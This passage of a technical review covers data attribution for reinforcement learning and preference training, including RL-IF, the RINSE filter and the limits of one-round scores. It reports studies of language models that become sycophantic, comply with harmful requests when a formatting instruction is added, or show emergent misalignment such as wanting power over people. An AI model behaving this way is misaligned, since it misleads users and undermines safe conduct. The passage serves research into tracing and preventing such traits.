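Omitting these controls would have changed this study's conclusion. Without the control for gradient length, the targeted estimators would have appeared to score about 4 to 5 times chance on the step-level test. Without the extra seeds and draws, the result of the test on individual responses could have been positive or negative, depending on which run came first.

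The checklist doesn't test the quantity that the scores are meant to estimate. None of its items requires removing a highly ranked rollout and repeating the update, and the labels in this experiment record which rollouts got a bonus, not how much each one changed the model. A method could pass all six checks and still misjudge the effect of a removal. A method would also lose points for correctly giving credit to unboosted responses in the same group.

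Nautiyal also reports an error that could spoil other studies. One run silently resumed from a checkpoint of an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed the files of the two, yet it passed a simple check that training had taken place. It failed a check that every run started fresh and that the total number of rollouts roughly equaled steps × batch size × responses per group, so Nautiyal excluded it. A mixed log like this would be a serious problem for attribution because the labels would partly describe rollouts that never influenced the final model.

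The study covers only one small model, one algorithm and one planted token, with three seeds. All the results for individual responses come from a single checkpoint step in each run and from regenerated text. Only GAS was tested on individual responses with the fluency control, so TracInCP and the TRAK-style estimator remain untested at this level. The preprint appeared on October 7, 2026, and has no independent replications yet.

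Methods much simpler than attribution can also find a planted token easily. Searching the responses for "QZXBT", ranking them by advantage, or multiplying the two scores nearly reproduces the ground truth by construction, as Nautiyal points out. Gradient scores would be worth computing for a behavior such as sycophancy, which is spread over a whole response and has no string to search for. Poor results on a planted token suggest that gradient scores may also do poorly in those cases, but they don't show how poorly, because the confounds may differ. Fluency, for example, would be a weaker guide to a habit that shows up in only a fifth of the responses, and gradient length would be a weaker guide to a habit that the model picks up while learning many other things.

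## Evidence from retraining over several rounds

A planted behavior can show whether a score finds the rollouts that earned a bonus, but not whether it predicts the effect of removing one. Testing that prediction requires deleting a record, training for a few more rounds and measuring the difference. Liu and colleagues did this for PPO on simulated control tasks. Four of the six researchers also developed the local framework, so they were testing how far their own earlier method extends.

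### Replaying old buffers or collecting new ones

After someone deletes a record from round 12, round 13 can train on either the original run's buffer or a new one that the changed policy collects. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the first option "replay" and the second "conditional intervention". The two give the same answer with a fixed dataset but can differ in online reinforcement learning.

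*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, defined replay-LOO, a leave-one-out effect measured by replaying training with every later buffer frozen. It took the target from the rollouts of a better, later policy. Rege names its four authors, all of whom belong to the six-person team that later did the October study. The abstract claims a strong correlation between estimated and actual effects but gives no figure. Because the actual effects also come from frozen buffers, even a perfect correlation would give no evidence about the sampling effect.

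Liu and colleagues then let the later buffers change. Their quantity, RL-LOO, is

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

where $\theta_T$ is the final policy's parameters and $\tilde\theta_T$ is what they would have been after a rerun without $z$. Here $z$ is a single use of a record in a single minibatch. The target $f$ is the return stand-in with its sign flipped, and the final policy serves as the reference. A positive value means that deleting the record lowered the stand-in, so the record was helpful.

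Because sampling is random, a rerun would end differently from the original even if nothing were deleted, so a single rerun mixes the record's effect with chance. Rege avoids this by keeping everything up to the deleted record fixed and averaging over all the buffers that could have followed. Liu and colleagues average over many reruns instead, which approximates the same thing.

### How a deletion reaches later rounds

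RL-IF is their estimator of RL-LOO, and it needs no retraining. It tracks $\Delta$, the shift in the parameters that the deletion causes, from one gradient step to the next. Within the record's own round, only curvature changes the shift. In later rounds there is also a sampling term:

$$\Delta_j = (I-\eta H_j)\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0$$

$\Delta_j$ is the shift after step $j$ of a round, and $\Delta_0$ is the shift at the start of that round, when the policy collected its buffer. The curvature term, in which $H_j$ is the Hessian of the minibatch's loss, carries the shift through the optimization.

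The matrix $B_j$ accounts for how a shift in the policy changes the data it collects. For each record in the minibatch, $B_j$ adds a fraction of that record's step equal to the relative change in the probability of collecting the record. If the shift makes an action 2% more likely, reruns will on average contain 2% more such records, so $B_j$ adds 2% of that record's step.

The score is the dot product of the final shift with the target's gradient. Tracking a separate shift for every record would take too much computation, so the algorithm starts at the end of training and carries the target's gradient back through the steps, scoring every record in one pass. Setting both $H_j$ and $B_j$ to zero gives the approximation used by the one-round score, in which the first shift stays unchanged through the later steps.

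### Differentiating through data collection

Hu and colleagues confined attribution to one round partly because sampling is "stochastic and non-differentiable". That is true of a particular sampled action, but the average over everything the policy might sample is a smooth function of its parameters. A standard identity gives the derivative:

$$\nabla_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\beta}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\beta}\big[g(x)\,\nabla_\beta\log P_\beta(x)^\top\big]$$

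The right-hand side can be computed from just the samples and the gradients of their log-probabilities, both of which PPO already has. Liu and colleagues get $B_j$ by setting $g$ to a record's training gradient. REINFORCE and the methods derived from it, including PPO, use the same identity, so the original objection was too strong.

Rege shows that one can estimate more than first-order effects if the learner influences later data only through the actions it chooses, the update rule and action probabilities are known, and the original policy had some chance of producing whatever the changed policy might produce. The method weights each logged future by the ratio of its probability under the changed policy to its probability under the original one. Training a language model on fixed prompts with a fixed reward model seems to meet these conditions.

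The conditions fail if later situations depend on the model in some unknown way, for example if a developer picks next week's prompts after looking at what the current model gets wrong. Rege also proves that replay can't fill this gap. Replaying every possible log can give the same results in two environments that respond differently to a deletion, because replay contains no information about how data collection would change.

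Liu and colleagues compute a narrower sampling term than the one in the identity. They replace the probability of collecting a state-action record with the probability of the action given the state, which leaves out changes in how often the policy reaches the state. For example, if a small change makes a simulated walker fall sooner, later buffers will contain fewer upright positions, and the computed term does not account for this.

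### Records whose effects reverse

Liu and colleagues found the LunarLander reversals by extending the horizon, the number of rounds over which they let a record's effect spread. They show two records that turn from harmful to helpful, and report that the opposite also happens.

These two cases show that reversals are possible, but they don't show how common reversals are. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues say that deleting one record often has a negligible effect compared with the randomness between reruns. They don't report how many reruns they averaged for the LunarLander cases.

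Records from late in an episode are overrated more systematically. Liu and colleagues don't explain why. The last steps before a landing or crash may teach the policy about positions it will soon stop reaching, so those lessons would help immediately but lose relevance as the approach changes.

Another experiment froze the later buffers and compared scores with the actual effects of deleting records over horizons of one to five rounds. At a horizon of one round, TracIn's gradient product correlated highly with those effects. This is essentially the within-round test that Hu and colleagues left out, and it supports using a one-round score to estimate what deleting a record would do by the end of its own round. This evidence covers only the deletion of a single use of a record, in a version of PPO without clipping.

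Over longer horizons, TracIn failed to capture the effects, while RL-IF's agreement with them declined slowly. Only the parameters could change in response in this experiment, so new data can't explain TracIn's failure. Changes in later gradient steps were enough to make the one-round score inaccurate.

### How well the scores predict retraining

The harder test is to collect new data after the deletion. Because the measured effect of a single deletion is so noisy, Liu and colleagues deleted 4,096 records at a time in two simulated running tasks, MuJoCo's Ant and HalfCheetah. They drew 100 random subsets of this size from two consecutive rounds of training. For each subset, they retrained without it 32 times, let the updated policy collect new rollouts, and averaged the change in the target. They then computed the rank correlation between the subsets' total scores and the measured changes.

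FrozenLake is small enough for a direct test, which compared the scores with leave-one-out effects over two rounds, again allowing later data to change. The test used 256 retraining runs and Pearson correlation.

| Score | Ant, subsets | HalfCheetah, subsets | FrozenLake, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 | – |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
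| RL-IF, optimization only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| RL-IF, with sampling | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

RL-IF has higher correlations than TracIn in both MuJoCo tasks, but all of the correlations are low. If the scores and the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.19 to 0.22 means that RL-IF correctly orders two random subsets by their effect about 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TracIn is correct about 52% of the time in Ant, where its correlation is indistinguishable from zero, and 55% of the time in HalfCheetah.

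Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the measured changes, which averaging over 32 reruns doesn't fully remove. This noise limits the correlation that even a perfect attribution score could reach, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate that limit.

Each deleted subset is also as large as a whole round's data, which is 4,096 records with the settings listed for these tasks. Summing individual scores assumes that the effects of deletions add up, which is least plausible for deletions this large. A score could predict single deletions better than these correlations suggest. But neither method helps much if a developer wants to delete a large batch of suspicious rollouts and predict the result two rounds later.

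The FrozenLake results are more favorable. TracIn reaches 0.538, at least matching the optimization-only version of RL-IF, although the errors are too large to rank the two. One-round scores can therefore keep much of their predictive value over a second round, at least in an environment with 11 non-terminal squares.

### How much the new data matter

In Ant and HalfCheetah, including the sampling term changes the correlation by 0.001 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect alone is often a good approximation. In FrozenLake, the sampling term raises the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687, which they present as a case where the term is worth keeping.

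New data may still matter in the MuJoCo tasks, despite the near-zero gain there. The computed term leaves out changes in which states the policy visits, and these probably matter more for a running robot than for most tasks. With two rounds, the policy also has only one chance to collect different data. And since the full estimator correlates with the truth at 0.2, a sampling effect could easily lie in the variation that neither version predicts.

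Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a small sampling effect. They bound its size relative to the optimization effect over $H$ later rounds by

$$(eH)^\alpha - 1$$

where $\alpha$ grows with the learning rate, the size of the training gradients and the sensitivity of the policy's probabilities to its parameters. Over five rounds, the bound is about 14% if $\alpha = 0.05$, but if $\alpha = 1$ it allows the sampling effect to be more than 12 times the optimization effect. So the bound is reassuring only when $\alpha$ is small, and they don't report $\alpha$ for any task.

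The theorem also requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to the number of rounds since the deleted record, which no single schedule can satisfy for records from different rounds. It requires the product of the learning rate, the number of steps in a round and the largest curvature to be below 1. For Ant, the measured curvature was 2,400 and the learning rate was 0.0001, with 20 passes over the buffer. Even with one step per pass, the product is 4.8, so the theorem doesn't cover Ant, although the sampling term added almost nothing there.

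To explain why FrozenLake differs, they compute the learning rate times the sensitivity of the policy's probabilities, divided by the curvature, for each task. This ratio is 0.0092 for FrozenLake, 0.000018 for HalfCheetah and 0.0000005 for Ant. Most of the gap comes from dividing by the curvature, which isn't how curvature enters $\alpha$. Without the division, FrozenLake's value is only about ten times the others. FrozenLake also uses SGD while the MuJoCo tasks use Adam, so their learning rates aren't directly comparable. The ratio is therefore a weak guide to where else the sampling term will matter.

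Rege reaches a similar conclusion about small learning rates for a two-armed bandit, a simpler setting in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The gap between replay and conditional intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Language models routinely give tokens probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

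Rege also proves that replay and intervention can have opposite signs over just two rounds. The paper's explanation uses an unrewarded pull, but under its example update rule such a pull does not change the policy. A rewarded pull shows the reversal more clearly. The rule adds $\eta/p$ to the log-odds of a rewarded arm, where $p$ is the probability of pulling it, so the increase is smaller when the policy is already more likely to choose that arm.

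Suppose the better arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 50%. The learner starts undecided, pulls the better arm and gets a reward. The target is the better arm's expected log-odds after one more pull. If the learner makes that pull itself, extra weight on the first reward makes it choose the better arm more often but take a smaller step each time. These two changes cancel exactly, so the first update's effect on the log-odds remains in full.

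Replay keeps the pulls as they were, so only the step sizes change. Pushes towards the better arm shrink, pushes away from it grow, and replay underestimates the benefit of the first reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, it gives about 93% of the true effect. At 3, which is absurdly high, it gives −50%, so the reward looks harmful. (This calculation uses Rege's update rule but isn't in the paper.)

### RINSE, a filter that looks several rounds ahead

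Liu and colleagues turned the optimization-only estimator into a filtering method called RINSE. It works on windows of up to five rounds:

1. Run PPO normally from parameters $\theta_k$ and stop the window early if the average return falls.
2. Use the last policy in the window as the reference for the return target, and score every record in the window.
3. Delete the records with the most negative scores, up to a set discard ratio.
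4. Go back to $\theta_k$ and train through the window again on the filtered buffers, without collecting new data.

Step 4 trains the policy on data from slightly different policies, and this mismatch grows with the length of the window. In tests on Ant and HalfCheetah with windows of one to ten rounds, results improved up to four or five rounds and then leveled off, with a slight decline at the longest windows.

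Liu and colleagues' main comparison includes IIF, but under different conditions from the original IIF experiments. All the methods use the version of PPO that penalizes drift from the old policy instead of clipping. They tuned the penalty's strength for standard PPO in each task. In FrozenLake they set it to zero, so the baseline there has neither clipping nor a penalty.

Both IIF and RINSE used the discard ratio that worked best for IIF, which was 50% in FrozenLake, 5% in BipedalWalker and 10% elsewhere. If anything, this slightly favors IIF. The original experiments also tuned the ratio for each task.

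The table shows how much data and time each filter needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of standard PPO's best return, averaged over the three levels. The figures are percentages of what standard PPO needed, so lower is better.

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3% | 74.9% | 110.2% | 103.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 57.7% | 45.4% | 75.0% | 63.9% |
| LunarLander | 52.6% | 49.8% | 76.1% | 89.9% |
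| BipedalWalker | 74.8% | 47.1% | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| Hopper | 72.2% | 63.9% | 94.5% | 88.9% |
| FrozenLake | 64.2% | 53.5% | 133.4% | 116.3% |

IIF needs less data than standard PPO in all six tasks, so its main result holds after a change of algorithm and in three new tasks. The savings are of the same order as in the original experiments, which used different performance levels. In both papers, for example, IIF saved 26% of the data needed to reach standard PPO's peak in BipedalWalker. In FrozenLake it saved 49% here and 19% originally.

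The time savings hold up less well. IIF takes 10% longer than standard PPO in Ant and 33% longer in FrozenLake, though the latter figure has a standard error of 26 percentage points. Its average time saving over the six tasks is about 3%. Hu and colleagues found that filtering made rounds slightly faster, but dividing each time figure here by the corresponding data figure suggests that IIF's rounds took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as standard PPO's.

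The extra time suggests slower scoring code, because the filter deletes data and should reduce the time spent on gradient steps. If so, the slowdown reflects this implementation more than the method. Anyone who expects IIF to save time should check that scoring is as fast as in the original code.

RINSE saved more data than IIF in every task, by 3 to 28 percentage points. It also had the highest peak return in every task, though in LunarLander the two filters were practically tied at 195 points, against 99 for standard PPO. The largest gap was in Ant, where standard PPO peaked at 734, IIF at 862 and RINSE at 1,643, with a standard error of 409 over three seeds.

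RINSE's reported times are hard to interpret. According to Liu and colleagues, scoring and retraining add 112% to the time of each round in Ant. Since RINSE needs 74.9% as much data as standard PPO, it should then take about 159% as long, but they report 103%. The figures for HalfCheetah don't match either, so the per-round overhead and the total training time were probably measured under different conditions.

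RINSE's advantage over IIF is consistent with later rounds containing useful information about a record's value, but RINSE also uses a later, usually better policy as its reference and trains through each window twice. In an ablation on Ant and HalfCheetah, this later reference gave a higher final return than the window's starting policy, which is closer to what IIF uses. So some of the advantage comes from a better reference, and attributing all of the rest to the curvature term would require a further control.

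The discard ratio matters too. In Ant, every ratio from 5% to 100% beat standard PPO by a wide margin. In HalfCheetah, ratios of 50% and 100% ended below standard PPO, which fits the earlier finding that deleting every negative record can backfire.

### The toxicity task again

Liu and colleagues also returned to GPT-Neo 2.7B and the task of writing less toxic text. They used a two-round window and deleted at most 10% of the responses for both IIF and RINSE. They replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that takes less computation. A RINSE step then took about 1.5 times as long as a standard one.

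RINSE reduced toxicity on the training prompts more than the other methods and reached a higher reward in the same number of steps. IIF improved only slightly faster than standard PPO, with a similar curve, whereas in the original experiment it had needed a third as many rounds to match standard PPO's reward.

The new baseline takes each gradient step on eight responses instead of one, which may leave less for a filter to improve. However, the new experiment also deletes far fewer responses, changes the optimizer to Adam and trains only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), so it can't show which change shrank IIF's lead.

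On test toxicity, they report that RINSE was on average more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. These figures come from the same Danish hate-speech detector as before, applied to continuations of English comments, so they are weak evidence about toxicity. The training curves are more informative because the reward model handles English, though the policy is also trained to score well on it.

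They did check whether the filtered model wrote worse text, which the original toxicity experiment didn't report. At matched toxicity, RINSE's continuations were slightly more predictable to a separate language model, with a median perplexity of 43.4 against 50.5 for the baseline. They also had more varied word sequences and a little less repetition. The perplexity gap is close to the size of the standard errors, so the results suggest only that RINSE didn't noticeably damage the text. If the Danish detector was also used to match toxicity, the two sets of continuations may not have been equally toxic.

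## What one-round scores can say about traits built over a whole run

A developer may want to explain flattery that built up over hundreds of rounds, far too many to rerun for every suspicious rollout. It takes less compute to score each round's records against the same target and add up the results. This gives an approximate history of how the target moved and which rollouts moved it, but it doesn't show what the final policy would have been without any one of those rollouts.

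### Adding up the rounds

Let $f$ be a target that stays the same for the whole run, such as the log-probability of a particular flattering reply. Each round starts from the parameters where the previous one ended, so over $K$ rounds

$$f(\theta_{K+1}) - f(\theta_1) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(\theta_{k+1}) - f(\theta_k)\big]$$

This is exact, whatever data the policy collected along the way. The scores then divide each round's change among its records, to first order:

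$$f(\theta_{k+1}) - f(\theta_k) \approx \frac{\eta_k}{b}\sum_i I_i^{(k)}$$

Garima and colleagues derived a similar sum for supervised training. If each step uses a single example and that example is credited with the step's whole change in test loss, the credits add up exactly to the total reduction in test loss. For minibatches, they saw no obvious way to divide a step's exact change among its examples, so they approximated each example's share with gradient products.

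Adding scores across rounds requires the factor $\eta_k/b$, which Hu and colleagues could omit within a single round. If the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 during a run, a record with a score of 2 moves the target ten times as far at the start as at the end. If gradient clipping shortens a step, the shares for that step must shrink by the same factor.

The developer can check this account by evaluating $f$ at the start and end of each round. If the scores predict a rise of 0.3 and $f$ rose by 0.1, the scores for that round are unreliable. The same measurements show in which rounds $f$ moved, so scores are needed only to find out which rollouts moved it.

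Scores for Hu and colleagues' return target can't be added across rounds, because its reference policy changes every round and the terms no longer cancel. The error can be large. Scores computed at the start of a round against its own buffer never have a negative total, so their sum would show steady progress even in a run whose return fell throughout. Scores for their action target can be added, because it follows the same action in the same state throughout training. A return target could also work if one late policy supplied the reference rollouts for every round, but nobody could compute the scores until that policy existed.

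Scoring a run afterwards also requires the parameters and buffer from every round. For the 109-round toxicity experiment, the parameters alone would take about 590 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The buffers must include the response text, which Nautiyal's logs did not contain.

### Why the sum is not a whole-run counterfactual

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses per round and shows some behavior with probability 0.01. In round 1, one response shows the behavior and earns a high reward, and the update raises the probability to 0.10. In round 2, ten responses show it and earn high rewards, and the update raises the probability to 0.60. Assume that no other rollouts matter and that the local scores are exact. The round 1 rollout then gets a credit of 0.09 and each of the ten round 2 rollouts gets 0.05. These credits add up to the full rise of 0.59.

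Without the first rollout, the probability would still have been 0.01 at the start of round 2. The buffer would have contained about one such response, and the probability would have been near 0.10 at the end of the round. The first rollout's whole-run effect is therefore about 0.50, more than five times its local credit.

Whole-run effects also don't add up to the change that occurred. Deleting one of the ten later rollouts lowers the probability by about 0.05, so the eleven effects total about 1.00, although the probability rose by only 0.59. The ten later rollouts are counted both in their own effects and in the effect of the first rollout, which made most of them possible.

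The 0.50 is an average over reruns. A buffer of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no example of a behavior that has probability 0.01, and in those reruns the behavior's probability would stay at 0.01 through round 2.

The effect also depends on when the run ends. In a third round, the original policy produces about 60 examples and might reach 0.95, while the policy without the first rollout produces about 10 and reaches 0.60. The effect has then fallen to 0.35. After a few more rounds it would be close to zero, because the deletion only delayed the behavior by a round.

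Even the local account depends on how the target measures the behavior. The next table applies three targets to the same two rounds. The last column gives the total predicted from the target's slope at the start of each round, as in the one-round shortcut, assuming that the policy's only parameter is the behavior's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Target | Change in round 1 | Change in round 2 | Round 1's share | Actual total | Predicted total |
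|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.50 | 15% | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Log-probability | 2.30 | 1.79 | 56% | 4.09 | 4.72 |
| Log-odds | 2.40 | 2.60 | 48% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The first rollout gets 1.8 times as much credit as each later one on the probability scale and 13 times as much on the log-probability scale. Both are correct, and better scores wouldn't settle which to use. Log targets give more weight to rounds in which a behavior was still rare, and they also make the first-order prediction more accurate here.

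### When a behavior has to be discovered

In this example, all but the first 0.09 of the first rollout's effect comes from changes in the data that the policy collects. Liu and colleagues found that such sampling effects added almost nothing over two rounds in Ant and HalfCheetah, but the simulated robots in those tasks try many slightly different movements in every round. If some of these are deleted, the policy will still produce similar ones, and the next buffer will look much the same. A rare behavior has no similar rollouts to replace it, and in this example one deletion changes its probability in the next round by a factor of ten.

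A change that large also makes the first-order estimate of the sampling effect fail. Liu and colleagues' estimator adjusts the contribution of each later record by the relative change in its probability. If the log-probability is roughly linear in the parameters, the estimated relative change from deleting the first rollout is $\ln(0.01/0.10) \approx -2.3$. The formula would then predict a 230% drop in the number of later rollouts, from 10 to −13, while the actual drop is 90%.

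Rege's method of reweighting logged data avoids this error but leaves too little usable data. It would give the logged run almost no weight, because ten such responses in a buffer of 100 are about two million times less likely at a probability of 0.01 than at 0.10.

Discovery matters even more if the behavior starts at one response in 10,000. A policy that writes 100 responses per round would take 100 rounds on average to produce it. Suppose the original run happened to produce it in round 1. If nothing else changed the probability, about 61% of reruns without that rollout would not produce the behavior in the next 50 rounds. Over the whole run, the first rollout could then account for most of the trait.

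Published experiments tend to skip this discovery stage, as Nautiyal's did by using a supervised warm-up. The preprint also cites Jørgenvåg and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can amplify broadly harmful behavior even when the rewards look harmless, but who needed a warm-up of roughly 100 examples before GRPO could teach the behavior. Because a warm-up replaces discovery, neither experiment can show how much the result would have depended on the first few rollouts without one.

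Liu and colleagues call it an open question when sampling effects dominate. These effects probably matter less for flattery, which many assistants already show before reinforcement learning starts, than for an unusual trick that exploits a flaw in the reward.

### Redundant rollouts

A trait can also have so many small causes that no single one matters. The closest evidence comes from preference data, which stay fixed during training, so sampling effects don't complicate the result. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

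To measure sycophancy, Blank and colleagues asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. DPO on 260,000 pairs raised this rate from 12% to 32%. If every pair contributed equally, each would account for less than 0.0001 percentage points of the increase.

Training on 75,000 pairs chosen at random from the half of the data that most strongly promoted sycophancy was enough to reach the same rate. Blank and colleagues conclude that one could remove over 70% of the dataset without affecting sycophancy, but that figure depends on which pairs remain.

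They also tried to filter out the cause with a method that compares each pair with the behavior's direction in the model's activations (its internal values). Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. This was a hard test to pass, because even if all 60,000 had come from the stronger half, about 65,000 pairs from that half and 135,000 others would have remained. The experiment with random subsets is therefore better evidence of redundancy than the failed filter.

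If a trait built over an RL run has a similarly diffuse cause, accurate one-round scores could still explain it poorly. The scores might correctly add up to the round's rise in the target while the top 20 rollouts account for 1% of it. Each rollout's leave-one-out effect would be close to zero, so deleting the top 20 would change little. Anyone who presents top rollouts as the source of a trait should therefore report what share of the round's change they explain.

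Larger groups of examples can be informative even when single examples aren't. In the half of the data that taught the behavior most strongly, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every preferred response and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training with the preferences reversed produced 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on data from different pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the two writers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy ($R^2 = 0.76$).

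In online reinforcement learning, the same policy writes all the responses in a round, so the natural groups are kinds of prompt and parts of the reward. Suppose GRPO's reward is the sum of a correctness score $c_i$ and a style score $s_i$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the total reward in the group, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma} + \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma}$$

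The plain score is proportional to the advantage at the start of a round, so it splits into the same two parts. Summing each part over all the rollouts estimates how much correctness and style each pushed the target. If the style part explains most of the rise in flattery, the developer can change the style reward without tracing the rise to a particular rollout. None of the PPO and GRPO experiments described so far tested this kind of breakdown.

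### Causes that do not resemble the trait

Sometimes the cause of a behavior is easy to recognize. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found such a case in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family that was also trained with DPO. The model mostly refused harmful requests, but it complied with 7.6% of them when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The highest-ranked of its 378,341 training pairs were harmful requests where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused.

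Xiao and Aranguri checked the ranking by retraining. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% after removing 30,000 at random. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 cut it to 1.7%. Swapping them in random pairs cut it to 5.0%, so part of the reduction from swapping didn't depend on the ranking.

They also tested LESS, which compares gradients. It did better than the activation method when they removed 3,000 pairs (3.8% against 5.1%) and worse when they removed 30,000 (5.8% against 2.9%). Their error bars cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, so small differences may be noise. Still, gradient products can evidently find a concentrated cause in fixed data. The largest reduction, 85%, came from removing all the pairs from the four source models that were most overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs.

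Blank and colleagues used the same activation method on sycophancy, but it failed, and the pairs did not reveal the cause. Only 11 pairs (0.004%) included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a wrong correction. A language model that judged all the pairs found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. A reader would reasonably conclude that these pairs teach the model to resist false claims.

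These pairs mostly came from models, and human preferences may work differently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the difference varied between datasets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that pressure to agree is localized and depends on the content and on how the annotators worked. Sycophancy may therefore have a concentrated cause in some datasets and a diffuse one in others.

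A response with a high gradient score for flattery may not look flattering, so a person can't confirm the score by reading the response. The only convincing check is to remove the response, or a group of responses like it, and repeat the training.

Emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after a model trains on a narrow task, is a clear case of a cause that looks unlike its effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) produced it in four models through supervised fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of unrelated open-ended questions. The paper cites other work in which reinforcement learning had the same result. If a reward model rated such advice highly, the top rollouts for "wants power over people" might be ordinary-looking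 answers about medication.

### Choosing a target for a trait

A score needs a single differentiable target, but a trait is a tendency across many conversations. Blank and colleagues' sycophancy rate is an average over 1,000 questions and 11 ways of objecting, such as asking whether the model is sure or claiming that a textbook disagrees. The model either switches its answer or doesn't, so the rate has no useful gradient. A developer would have to use a differentiable stand-in, such as the average log-probability of replies that give in.

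Measured sycophancy depends on the prompts. When Blank and colleagues used objections that named a specific wrong answer, every model was more sycophantic, although the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. They also distinguish excessive praise from agreement with false claims, and cite evidence that models represent the two separately. Scores against a target built from compliments may therefore miss the rollouts that taught the model to agree with false claims.

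Adding up scores across rounds also requires a fixed target, but Nautiyal's results show that the target should come from responses in which the behavior occurs, and those change as the policy changes. A model might flatter users with "What a great question" in round 5 and with detailed praise of their reasoning in round 80. The log-probability of the first phrase could then fall even as flattery increased overall. One option is to collect flattering replies from several checkpoints and use them all as the target for every round.

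Another option is a direction in the model's activations. Xiao and Aranguri computed one by averaging the activation differences between harmful and harmless replies to 150 prompts. When they added it to the pre-DPO model's activations, compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%, so the direction influences the behavior. Activations for harmful responses were also similar before and after DPO, with cosines of 0.89 to 0.96. A direction like this might remain usable over many rounds, but it would need to be rechecked at later checkpoints.

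An accurate score for such a target can still mislead. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that produce misaligned behavior when strengthened. They searched a million web documents for the ones that activated each feature most strongly, and these were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But training on these human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, even after the team reformatted them as answers to prompts.

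Prompt-response pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did produce misalignment, in up to 10.4% of answers, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents at the same learning rate. So the content of the documents contributed to misalignment, but only when it was presented in some forms. Vetter and colleagues also note that their attribution is correlational, because they didn't test whether the documents had taught the models these features.

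A one-round score against one of these features could correctly identify the documents that strengthen the feature, and a developer could wrongly conclude that those documents cause the trait. The simplest safeguard is to measure the trait itself in sampled conversations at several checkpoints. If the feature rises mostly in the first 50 rounds but the sycophancy rate rises only after round 80, the scores don't explain the sycophancy.

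### Questions that scores can and cannot answer

The table assumes a fixed target and saved buffers and parameters for every round.

| Question about the trait | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| In which rounds did the target rise? | Evaluating the target at each checkpoint, without scores |
| Which rollouts pushed the target up in round 12? | One-round scores, if their total matches the measured change |
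| Did one kind of prompt or one part of the reward do most of the pushing? | One-round scores, added up within each group |
| Would the target have risen less in round 12 without these rollouts? | Repeating round 12 without them |
| Would the trait be weaker at the end of the run without them? | Many reruns from round 12 that collect new data |
| Would filtering similar rollouts in every round prevent the trait? | Whole training runs with and without the filter, over several seeds |
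| Does the target measure the trait? | Behavioral tests, which scores can't replace |
| Which single rollout caused a trait that thousands of rollouts reinforced? | No method can answer this, because there may be no such rollout |
| Did the trait exist before reinforcement learning began? | Testing the starting model, since scores cover only changes during the run |

After DPO, OLMo 3's developers trained it further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy stayed stable during this stage. If the attribution target tracked the sycophancy rate, accurate scores for every RL round would therefore add up to roughly zero. Each round would still have top-ranked rollouts, but none of them would explain why the finished model gives in to its users so often, because most of the increase came from the DPO preference pairs.
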